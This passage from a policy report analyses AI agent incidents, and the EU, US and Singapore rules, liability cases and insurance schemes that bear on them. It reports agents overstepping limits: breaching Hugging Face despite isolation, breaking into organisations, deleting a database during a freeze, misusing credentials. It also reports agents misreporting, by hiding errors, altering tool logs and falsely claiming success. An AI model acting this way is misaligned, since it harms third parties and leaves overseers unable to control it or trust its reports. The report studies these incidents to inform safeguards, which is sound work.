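After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar cases, in which its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests with a partner, Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected, and they treated the real network as part of a simulation. The earliest case was in April, and nobody noticed until late July. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined "Responsible AI"* quotes Anthropic as saying that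 the two organisations it could reach "had not previously detected the activity".

Better training would probably have helped less here than at Hugging Face, because the models were working from a false description of their surroundings. The obvious safeguard was to disconnect the machines from the internet, and an inspector could have checked that they were disconnected before the test began.

### How the five cases compare

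| Case | Would better trained safety have helped? | Would an enforced limit have helped? | Time until the victim knew who was responsible | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database, 2025 | Yes, if the model obeyed the freeze | Yes, by blocking deletion of live data | None, since the customer was using the product | Replit promised a refund |
| Kiro and the AWS outage, reported in 2026 | Possibly, but the cause is disputed | Yes, through narrower access or a second approval | None inside Amazon | No payment reported |
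| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably, by reducing the number of attackers | The existing one failed, but monitoring might have stopped the agents | 10 days | OpenAI paid for its own investigation, and Hugging Face asked for $100 million in computing |
| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal, June 2026 | Probably | Probably, through isolation from the internet | About three months | No payment reported |
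| Claude models breach three organisations, found in July 2026 | Doubtful, because the models had false information | Probably, through a working internet block | About three months in the earliest case | No payment reported |

Fairly ordinary limits would probably have prevented four of the five incidents. The Hugging Face incident is the exception, and it may be the best guide to future incidents, because more agents will soon be capable enough to look for flaws in the limits around them. Companies will then need monitoring and better training as well as permissions.

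Liability has hardly been tested in cases like these. Constantin cites a CNBC report that the September lawsuit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI systems. The pressure on OpenAI came mostly from bad publicity as it prepared to go public. A small, little-known developer with no share sale ahead would have felt much less pressure.

### What OpenAI's published cases achieve

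In September and October 2026, OpenAI published a growing list of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. It is an achievement that no victim or court had to force each case into the open, but outsiders had a lot to do with how the list came about.

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after the report appeared (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). Researchers had documented activity there going back to mid-May, including more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Days later, researchers found that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

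OpenAI then published six cases, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six cases involved unreleased models in training or testing. Some models hid errors or misused login details (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

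On 6 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more cases would follow but none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later, OpenAI published four more and rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Those two had taken months to discover or disclose. Altman may still have been right, because the Hugging Face breach, which was already public, was so severe. But outsiders cannot easily check, since OpenAI both rates the cases and decides which to publish.

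Because of the disclosures, Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, and Anthropic looked for similar cases and found three. But disclosures can also be used against the developer that makes them. The complaint in the September lawsuit quotes OpenAI's own description of its test. Accountability should work this way, but it gives other developers a reason to publish less. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the companies that search hardest for incidents at a disadvantage, and a reporting duty for all developers would reduce that disadvantage.

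Disclosure is also more credible when outsiders can examine the evidence. Three investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Hua and colleagues report that the investigators found agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Investigators cannot simply trust a transcript that the agent was able to change.

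Six days is also short, given that OpenAI had used AI systems to scan more than 7 billion log entries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep certain information about their agents and give it to investigators on request. Investigators could rely on this more than on an invitation, which the developer can withdraw or never make.

### A survey of 52 incidents

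Ng and colleagues looked for a pattern in 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models, from Microsoft's launch of the Tay chatbot in March 2016 to January 2026. They collected the cases from research papers, news reports, security companies' reports, researchers' disclosures, and databases of incidents and software flaws.

They sorted each failure by its main type of attack and asked whether working safeguards outside the model could have blocked or contained it. The safeguards included input and output filters, permission checks, isolation and monitoring. They judged that these safeguards would have fully prevented 40 of the incidents (77%) and reduced the harm in another 11 (21%). The remaining incident involved CICERO, Meta's AI system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and they attributed it mainly to the system's own goals.

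The result of 40 out of 52 supports enforced limits, but less strongly than it appears to. Ng and colleagues asked whether outside safeguards would have worked, but not whether better training would have. In the Replit case, either a restricted login or an obedient model would have saved the database. If the researchers had asked only about training, they might also have classed many of the 52 incidents as preventable.

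Hindsight makes the safeguards look better too. Someone who knows that an agent deleted a database can easily name a rule that would have stopped it. The person who set up the agent had to guess which of many possible mistakes to guard against, and every extra rule would have slowed legitimate work. A ban on all database changes would have prevented the Replit deletion, but it would have made the agent of little use for building software.

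The coding also assumes that the safeguard works. The survey ended before the Hugging Face breach, but a coder using this method might well class that breach as preventable by isolation, even though OpenAI had isolation and it failed. The method makes it hard to distinguish a company that never installed a safeguard from one whose safeguard an agent defeated, although the two would need different remedies.

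Public accounts often leave out the facts needed to classify an incident. A coder who accepts Amazon's account of the Kiro outage will attribute it to access settings, while one who accepts the news reports may blame the agent's decision. Ng and colleagues were also arguing for outside safeguards, and their paper does not report how often independent coders agreed with their judgements. They publish their coding decisions so that others can check them, and they describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused every incident.

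In 32 reviewed cases, one of them disputed, an AI system wrongly reported that it had succeeded. The reviewers concluded that checking the evidence would have exposed each false report. But when an agent had already destroyed something, such a check would have come too late, and only an earlier limit, such as a permission check, could have prevented the loss.

In a fairer test, researchers would set the safeguard's rules before looking at the incidents. They could then run it on logs from both harmful and ordinary tasks, and measure how much harm it would have stopped and how much useful work it would have blocked. OpenAI did part of this when it ran its automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face breach and found that the reviewer would have flagged many dangerous actions. Results from harmful tasks alone don't show how often the reviewer would have interrupted harmless ones.

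### Cases that never reach the record

Even perfect coding could not correct for missing incidents. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 false invoices to companies whose payment software has no list of approved payees. The companies' agents recognise 950 of them because of their training and pay the other 50. A researcher who studies the 50 losses will find that a payee list would have stopped all of them and that training stopped none, because nobody reported the 950 losses that training prevented.

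Incident reports are good at showing which safeguard was missing, but not which one prevents more harm overall. If companies used lists of approved payees with badly trained models, most of the reported losses would be ones that a list cannot stop, such as a real supplier billing for cement it never delivered. A researcher reading those reports might conclude that companies should concentrate on better training.

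Untraceable agents also distort the record, because incidents are hard to study when no one knows which company is behind the agent. That is largely why all five cases above involve an agent whose company was eventually identified, and it makes them a poor basis for estimating how often victims can trace an agent. If OpenAI had not noticed its agents' activity, the public record of the Hugging Face breach might consist of one company's account of an attack by an unknown model. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse, and these people may also be missing from the statistics that a regulator would use to decide whether agents need IDs.

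The record also overrepresents developers that keep good logs and have staff to search them. OpenAI and Anthropic account for three of the five cases, but this is not evidence that their agents are more dangerous than those of companies that have never looked for incidents.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's own collection, has the same limitation. METR relies mostly on public reports and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies hid or failed to catch. The collection includes two cases that companies shared anonymously.

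Regulators could reduce these gaps by having outsiders examine random samples of agents' logs and record blocked attempts as well as actual harm. The logs would have to be kept long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for roughly three months, which Forrester notes is longer than many logs last.

Like tests before deployment, random samples of logs would miss most rare failures, so developers would also need to search all their logs automatically. Neither method would catch failures by an agent that someone runs on a home computer.

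## What laws and courts now require

Safety requirements mostly apply before a company deploys an agent, logging and reporting duties apply while the agent is working, and liability applies after it has done harm. As of December 2026, liability rules cover most agents but few safety requirements do, because the EU has postponed its main ones and the United States has no general federal law on AI.

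### The EU's postponed safety requirements

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the law firm CMS, its bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

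The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which serve purposes on an official list or act as safety components in regulated products. For these systems:

- The provider, usually the developer, must look for foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them throughout the system's life.
- The system must be accurate and robust, and must resist attacks. That includes inputs designed to make it fail, such as prompt injections.
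- A person must be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it.
- The system must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months.

The AI Act requires both intrinsic safety and accountability. Risk management and robustness prevent harm, while logs help establish who was responsible for it. Human oversight is an enforced limit only if the software cannot act without a person's approval.

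These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the official list, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Agents that run factory machines will come under separate machinery rules, which the Commission must update by the same date.

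The postponement could last much longer for some agents. If a developer puts a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling systems of the same design without meeting the duties until it significantly changes that design. Developers update agents often, so the length of the postponement depends largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

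Many consequential agents will never count as high-risk under the AI Act. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not apply to the construction company's agent even if it handled millions of euros. A hospital agent that reallocates ventilators would very likely be covered, either as medical software or as an emergency triage system. That fits the argument for putting safety first where harm is irreversible. But the list is based on a system's purpose, and it does not include general coding agents, even though one could delete a company's only copy of its records.

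A transparency duty already applies to ordinary agents. Since August 2026, providers of systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. A clerk at the cement supplier would learn that an agent had placed the order, but not whose agent it was.

### Liability for defective software in the EU

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. Someone injured by an agent would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer had been careless.

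Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes two further advantages for claimants. A court can order the company to present its evidence in an understandable form. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data outside professional use. The construction company could not use it to recover the $40,000, and a firm whose agent deleted its customer database could not claim for that loss.

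Manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might argue this about a completely new type of attack, but could hardly argue it about prompt injection in general, because developers have measured it and published the results for years. Countries can exclude the defence, as Finland does.

By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had put the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. An EU directive generally does not bind private companies until national law implements it, so victims in countries that implement it late may have to rely on older rules. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

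The delay to the AI Act also weakens this liability. Under the directive, a court must presume a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. A patient could eventually invoke this presumption by showing a breach of the AI Act's robustness duty, but not while that duty is postponed. Safety rules can therefore make liability easier to enforce, which the economists' comparison of the two leaves out.

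The European Commission also proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims who have to prove fault by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The withdrawal matters most for claims against deployers, because the product directive mostly does not cover them. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal.

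### State laws in the US and Singapore's framework

California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. As Yao describes it, the law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that someone else was at fault. If Heyneman had sued over the Davos sponsorship, the agent's developer could not have used the agent's autonomy as a defence, but could have argued that the instructions were too vague. Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024, which prevents companies from blaming generative AI when they break the state's consumer-protection laws.

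AB 316 does not settle how to divide a loss among several companies. Suppose a builder's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent, made by different developers, misinterpret each other's messages and agree on ten times too much cement. Srinivasan (2026) suggests that legislators choose among making the developers jointly liable, dividing the loss by fault, and presuming that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible. If one developer could not pay, joint liability would protect the victim best.

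California also has a law, SB 53, that applies before any harm occurs. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer would not have to report a false payment.

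Contract law is older and applies to more agents. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which software can form a contract even if nobody has reviewed the terms. The law is less clear about what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the outcome will probably depend on how much authority the customer gave the agent, how much it appeared to have, and what confirmations its workflow included. A business that asks the customer to confirm large purchases would be in a stronger position to enforce them.

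Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends restricting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, requiring human approval at important checkpoints, testing agents before deployment and training the people who use them. Companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the framework. Its advice on limiting access is closer to what would have stopped the false invoice than anything now in force in the EU or California.

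### What courts have decided

Courts have so far been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent might have booked the ticket.

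Professionals who rely on AI remain responsible for their work. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and fined them $5,000. This result is fair for lawyers, who can look up a case before citing it, but it would be less fair for a clerk who has to approve hundreds of payments an hour and has little time to check each one.

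Two cases have tested whether the company that supplies the AI can also be responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the July 2024 ruling that let them argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed for a nationwide group. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A Florida court let product-liability claims proceed in May 2025, and the companies later agreed to settle. Neither case has produced a final judgment that a developer was liable, but the rulings make it harder for a supplier to get a claim dismissed early.

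In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts and shopping for them. The judge found that Amazon would probably succeed in showing that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. An appeals court put the order on hold about a week later. If other courts adopt the judge's reasoning, websites will be able to refuse agents by legal as well as technical means.

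The largest case so far is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

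California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits, and it wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices. That order could matter more than the penalties because it might impose safety requirements that no legislature has passed. However, it would bind only OpenAI and would come after the harm that prompted it.

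### The gap in developers' liability

These cases have not settled when the developer of a model must pay for what an agent does with it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. The Hugging Face breach shows where such gaps can arise, because each of the obvious legal claims against OpenAI would run into difficulty:

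- **Computer crime.** The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent's conduct could be criminal if a person did the same, but leave nobody legally responsible, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.
- **Product liability.** OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not sold them to anyone, and product liability generally covers only products that a company has supplied.
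- **Negligence.** Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI took less care than it should have, but there is little agreement on what reasonable care in such a test involves. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages to strangers whose losses are purely financial.

Legislators or courts could impose strict liability, which would remove the need to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo considers this unlikely under current law if courts see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing anyway, as it has in computer security. That will take time because the standard of care develops case by case.

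Other lawyers think that existing law handles AI agents better than this. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) present a Stanford white paper arguing that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, similarly finds AI less disruptive to liability law than most people assume. Their view can be reconciled with the more pessimistic one, because victims can usually name a company to sue but may be unable to prove fault or recover the kind of loss they suffered. AB 316 therefore removes an excuse for developers but leaves most of these problems unsolved.

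Bills in Congress would go further. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's proposal would help a victim like Hugging Face more, because the company would not have to argue about how well OpenAI had designed its test.

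Under British law on self-driving cars, an insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a similar shift in liability for AI agents, based on five levels of autonomy. Users would carry most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers would carry more of it at the highest.

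Paying victims first is a good idea, but the levels would be hard to apply. Regulators approve a car's self-driving features before it goes on the road, whereas a deployer can change an agent's autonomy in a minute by turning off its confirmation requests. The developer should not have to pay more because of that choice unless it made the setting dangerously easy to change.

### Whether liability needs a register

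Supporters of registration argue that none of these liability rules will work if victims cannot find the person behind an agent. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) notes that to begin a lawsuit, the victim has to deliver legal papers to a named defendant at an address. Companies must register a name, an address and someone to receive such papers, so a customer can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders. If an agent signs contracts for days without supervision, the other side may have nobody to sue.

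Hadfield proposes a public register that links each agent to a person or business responsible for it. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. The state could then stop a dangerous agent by revoking its registration, since other companies could no longer legally deal with it. The register could therefore help prevent harm as well as assign responsibility, but only if the agent's trading partners obey the law.

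A private register, like the one Hadfield and colleagues designed at their workshop, can govern only its members and the parties to a transaction, as Hadfield points out. If an unregistered agent damages the website of a company that never agreed to deal with it, a private register has no authority over either side.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration:

1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
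2. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with legal protections to encourage people to join.
3. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a contract for resolving disputes.

Werbach expects the resulting information to help insurers price the risk, so that the system could sustain itself without a government mandate. But one of the rewards for joining is limited liability, and an owner who can lose at most a $100,000 bond has little reason to prevent a $10 million loss. Courts could remove the protection from owners who abuse it, as they sometimes do with companies, but it would be safer to allow limited liability only when the bond matches the possible harm.

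*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that strict liability would deter companies from using agents unless they had infrastructure to manage and insure the risk. This seems overstated, since employers already insure against their employees' mistakes. The paper also promotes an architecture that its authors designed.

Liability depends on registration only when agents are anonymous. Moffatt knew which airline to sue, and the company whose agent paid the false invoice is also known. Lawsuits and incident reports do leave out victims who never found anyone to blame, but a register would help only with identification. Hugging Face already knew OpenAI's role, so a register would not have made it easier to prove OpenAI negligent.

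### Making the agent a legal person

Some legislators would go beyond registering agents and let people sue them directly. Legal personhood, which companies already have, is the capacity to sue and be sued, and usually to own property and make contracts. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a form of company that people would own but only agents would operate. Argentina's Congress was considering the bill in August 2026. A Delaware proposal from July would create a similar entity called an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

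The case for giving agents legal personhood is partly practical. If agents make thousands of contracts a day, tracing each one to a human owner is expensive, and a business may refuse to deal with an agent it cannot sue. Suing the agent's own company would be simpler. The law could also give that company duties, such as paying taxes and acting in its clients' interests.

The main objection to making AI agents legal persons is that their owners could avoid liability. Suppose someone sets up an agent-run company with $10,000 and withdraws the profits every month. If the agent causes $1 million in losses, the victims could win a lawsuit against the company but would collect only about 1% of their losses. Air Canada's failed argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would be much stronger if the chatbot were legally a separate person.

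Owners can already limit their losses by running an agent through an ordinary company. But such a company has human directors, whom courts can hold personally responsible for some wrongs and ban from running other companies. A company run only by agents might have no person whom courts could sanction in these ways. Hadfield would require agents with legal personhood to hold assets or insurance, which would cover claims against them up to the amount held.

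Hadfield and colleagues doubt that personhood is necessary for accountability, because existing law can already hold people and companies responsible. That seems right for now. A register that names a human or an ordinary company would give victims someone to sue without creating a new way to avoid paying damages.

### Do regulators choose accountability because they cannot specify safety?

A common explanation for the emphasis on liability is that regulators do not yet know what safety rules to write. Hadfield says the complexity and speed of AI make it "almost impossible to specify in any detail" what developers should do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers to report some safety test results, but did not say which tests to run. SB 53 likewise leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks.

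The EU's timetable also seems to support this explanation. Its strict product liability takes effect in December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties. The European Commission had proposed tying the start of those duties to the availability of technical standards, which were late. The final regulation set fixed dates instead, but still gave the late standards as a reason.

However, the EU kept its safety requirements, though it postponed them, and withdrew a liability law that would have helped victims in the meantime, so it did not choose accountability over safety. The regulation also cites administrative reasons for the delay, including late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The EU postponed the logging duty along with the robustness duty, although record-keeping is far easier to specify than resistance to every attack.

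The White House prefers liability on principle, and would presumably still do so if good technical standards existed. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

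Regulators can also require safety without specifying how to achieve it. The amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's recitals suggest measures such as refusal training, filters and usage restrictions, but leave the choice to the provider.

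Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set an outcome, such as an accident rate below that of human drivers, and license private regulators to work out the technical requirements. Each developer would choose one of these regulators and follow its rules. Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient, so the scheme depends on the government withdrawing licences from regulators that fail to achieve the outcome.

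The explanation is about half right. Nobody can yet write a detailed standard for how a model should behave in unfamiliar situations, which helps explain why the EU's safety rules are late. That difficulty does not explain why there are no simple requirements for enforced limits, such as a list of approved payees, which an inspector could check today.

### The main duties and proposals in December 2026

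| Measure | Lever | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain AI practices | Intrinsic safety | Before deployment and during use | First bans in force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Both | Before deployment and during use | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Accountability | During use | In force since 2 August 2026 |
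| EU high-risk duties: risk management and robustness | Intrinsic safety | Before deployment and during use | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU high-risk duty: human oversight | Enforced limit, if the system cannot act without approval | During use | Postponed to the same dates |
| EU high-risk duty: logging | Accountability | During use | Postponed to the same dates |
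| EU Product Liability Directive | Accountability | After harm | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Accountability | After harm | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Both | Before deployment and after incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Accountability | After harm | In force since January 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Both | Before deployment and during use | Voluntary, published in January 2026 |
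| Hawley–Murphy bill and Trahan draft | Accountability | After harm | Proposed |
| Public registration of agents | Accountability, plus a limit if the state can revoke registration | Before deployment and during use | Proposed by Hadfield and Werbach |
| Legal personhood for agent-run companies | Accountability, though owners might use it to avoid liability | After harm | Proposed in Argentina and Delaware |

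## What insurers and corporate buyers require

Few laws yet require enforced limits on ordinary agents, but insurers and corporate customers can demand them by contract. An insurer can refuse to cover a payment agent that lacks a list of approved payees, and a customer can refuse to buy one. Cyber insurers already impose a similar condition by requiring clients to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login.

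### How insurance could make agents safer

An insurer pays when an agent it covers does harm, so it profits from preventing the harm. In principle, this turns accountability into intrinsic safety through a cycle:

1. The insurer, or a body it trusts, sets a standard that agents must meet.
2. An auditor tests each agent against the standard.
3. The insurer charges less for safer agents and refuses to cover the worst ones.
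4. Claims show which safeguards failed, and the insurer updates the standard.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, wants to build this cycle for agents. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, two of its founders and a colleague (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) argue that government rules will struggle to keep up with AI, while insurers have to assess its risks accurately to make money. They use copyright as an example. In 2023, Microsoft promised to cover copyright claims against customers over their use of its AI tools, and companies such as OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises within months. Smaller vendors bought insurance to make their own promises credible. A small vendor may therefore need insurance to win large customers, and may have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it.

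AIUC would profit if companies accepted this argument. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC raised $15 million to offer the standard, the audits and the insurance together. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicts a $500 billion market by 2030. The argument about incentives is still sound, but Shavell's work suggests that it holds mainly for safeguards an insurer can check, such as a payee list.

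### What policies cover in 2026

AIUC also led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the most detailed study of this market. In it, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies that never mention AI, such as cyber and professional liability cover. Insurers call this silent cover. They have not charged for the risk, and their customers cannot be sure that a claim will succeed.

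The 90% figure can only be rough, because insurers that never asked about agents have little data on them. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that legal liability had held back AI use at larger companies.

Trout and colleagues also argue that agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. By their index, AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst incidents became more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. If their argument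 is right, premiums could rise even as agents fail less often, because an insurer has to hold more capital against rare, large losses than against frequent, small ones.

Insurers have responded partly by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It lets an insurer refuse claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI, as Rosanes explains in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow their cover through new definitions or application questions, which a customer could easily miss.

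Other insurers now cover AI explicitly. CFC, for example, is adding AI wording to its cyber and professional liability policies. Specialist policies cover losses from information the AI invents, data leaks and reputational damage, with limits of up to $50 million. Insurers often exclude losses that could affect many customers at once, such as those from a large outage at the underlying model's supplier.

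It is still unclear who would pay for the false invoice. General liability insurance mainly covers harm to other people, so the construction company would probably claim for its stolen $40,000 under a crime or cyber policy. Rosanes describes a similar problem at the engineering firm Arup, where an employee sent criminals about $25 million after video calls with fake executives. A claim like that could fall under several policies, and the insurer might argue that the employee made the transfer voluntarily. Even a policy that covers losses when an employee is deceived may not cover them when an agent is.

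Most cyber policies cover an attack only if it involves an unauthorised person or malicious code deployed by one, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face without a person directing them, so it is unclear whether such a policy would pay.

### A deposit that pays when an agent breaks a promise

In October 2026, Hua and colleagues proposed "verifiable agent insurance", which would stop a provider from defeating a customer's claim by hiding or altering its logs. For the agent that pays suppliers, it would work like this:

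1. The provider promises that the agent will pay only listed accounts, and writes the promise as a rule that software can check. It sets a payout of, say, $40,000 and deposits the money in an account controlled by a program on a blockchain.
2. Recording software logs every action and approval. After each entry, it sends the construction company a signed hash of the log so far, so the company can detect later changes.
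3. If the company finds a payment to an unlisted account, it files a claim and posts a bond, which it loses if the claim fails.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If the log is missing or does not match the hashes, the company wins.
5. Otherwise, the verifier runs the rule on the log. If the agent broke the promise, the program pays the company automatically.

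The researchers tested how often such rules would catch a violation, first with the records that existing agents keep and then with better ones. The better records, for example, stored a customer's approval as a separate entry instead of leaving it in the conversation.

| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught with existing records | Caught with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection attacks (AgentDojo) | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not tested |
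| Customer service (τ³-bench) | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| Office work (ClawsBench) | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| All, using the AgentDojo result in both columns | 709 | 451 (64%) | 566 (80%) |

The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, where the rules could be written to block a specific attack. One rule forbade the agent to send the exact phishing link used in the test, which a real provider would not know beforehand. The customer-service result is probably a better guide to how well the method would work with most agents today. The method suits payments unusually well, because a provider can write a rule against paying unlisted accounts without knowing the fraudster's wording in advance.

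False alarms are a bigger problem. The rules wrongly flagged 6.7% of the 298 clean runs with existing records, and 7.4% with better ones. One false alarm occurred when a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, which was not on the approved list. If one run in 1,000 contained a real violation, the rules with better records would flag about 90 clean runs for every real violation they caught. Because a dishonest customer could search for false alarms and claim on them, few providers would risk $40,000 on any but the clearest rules.

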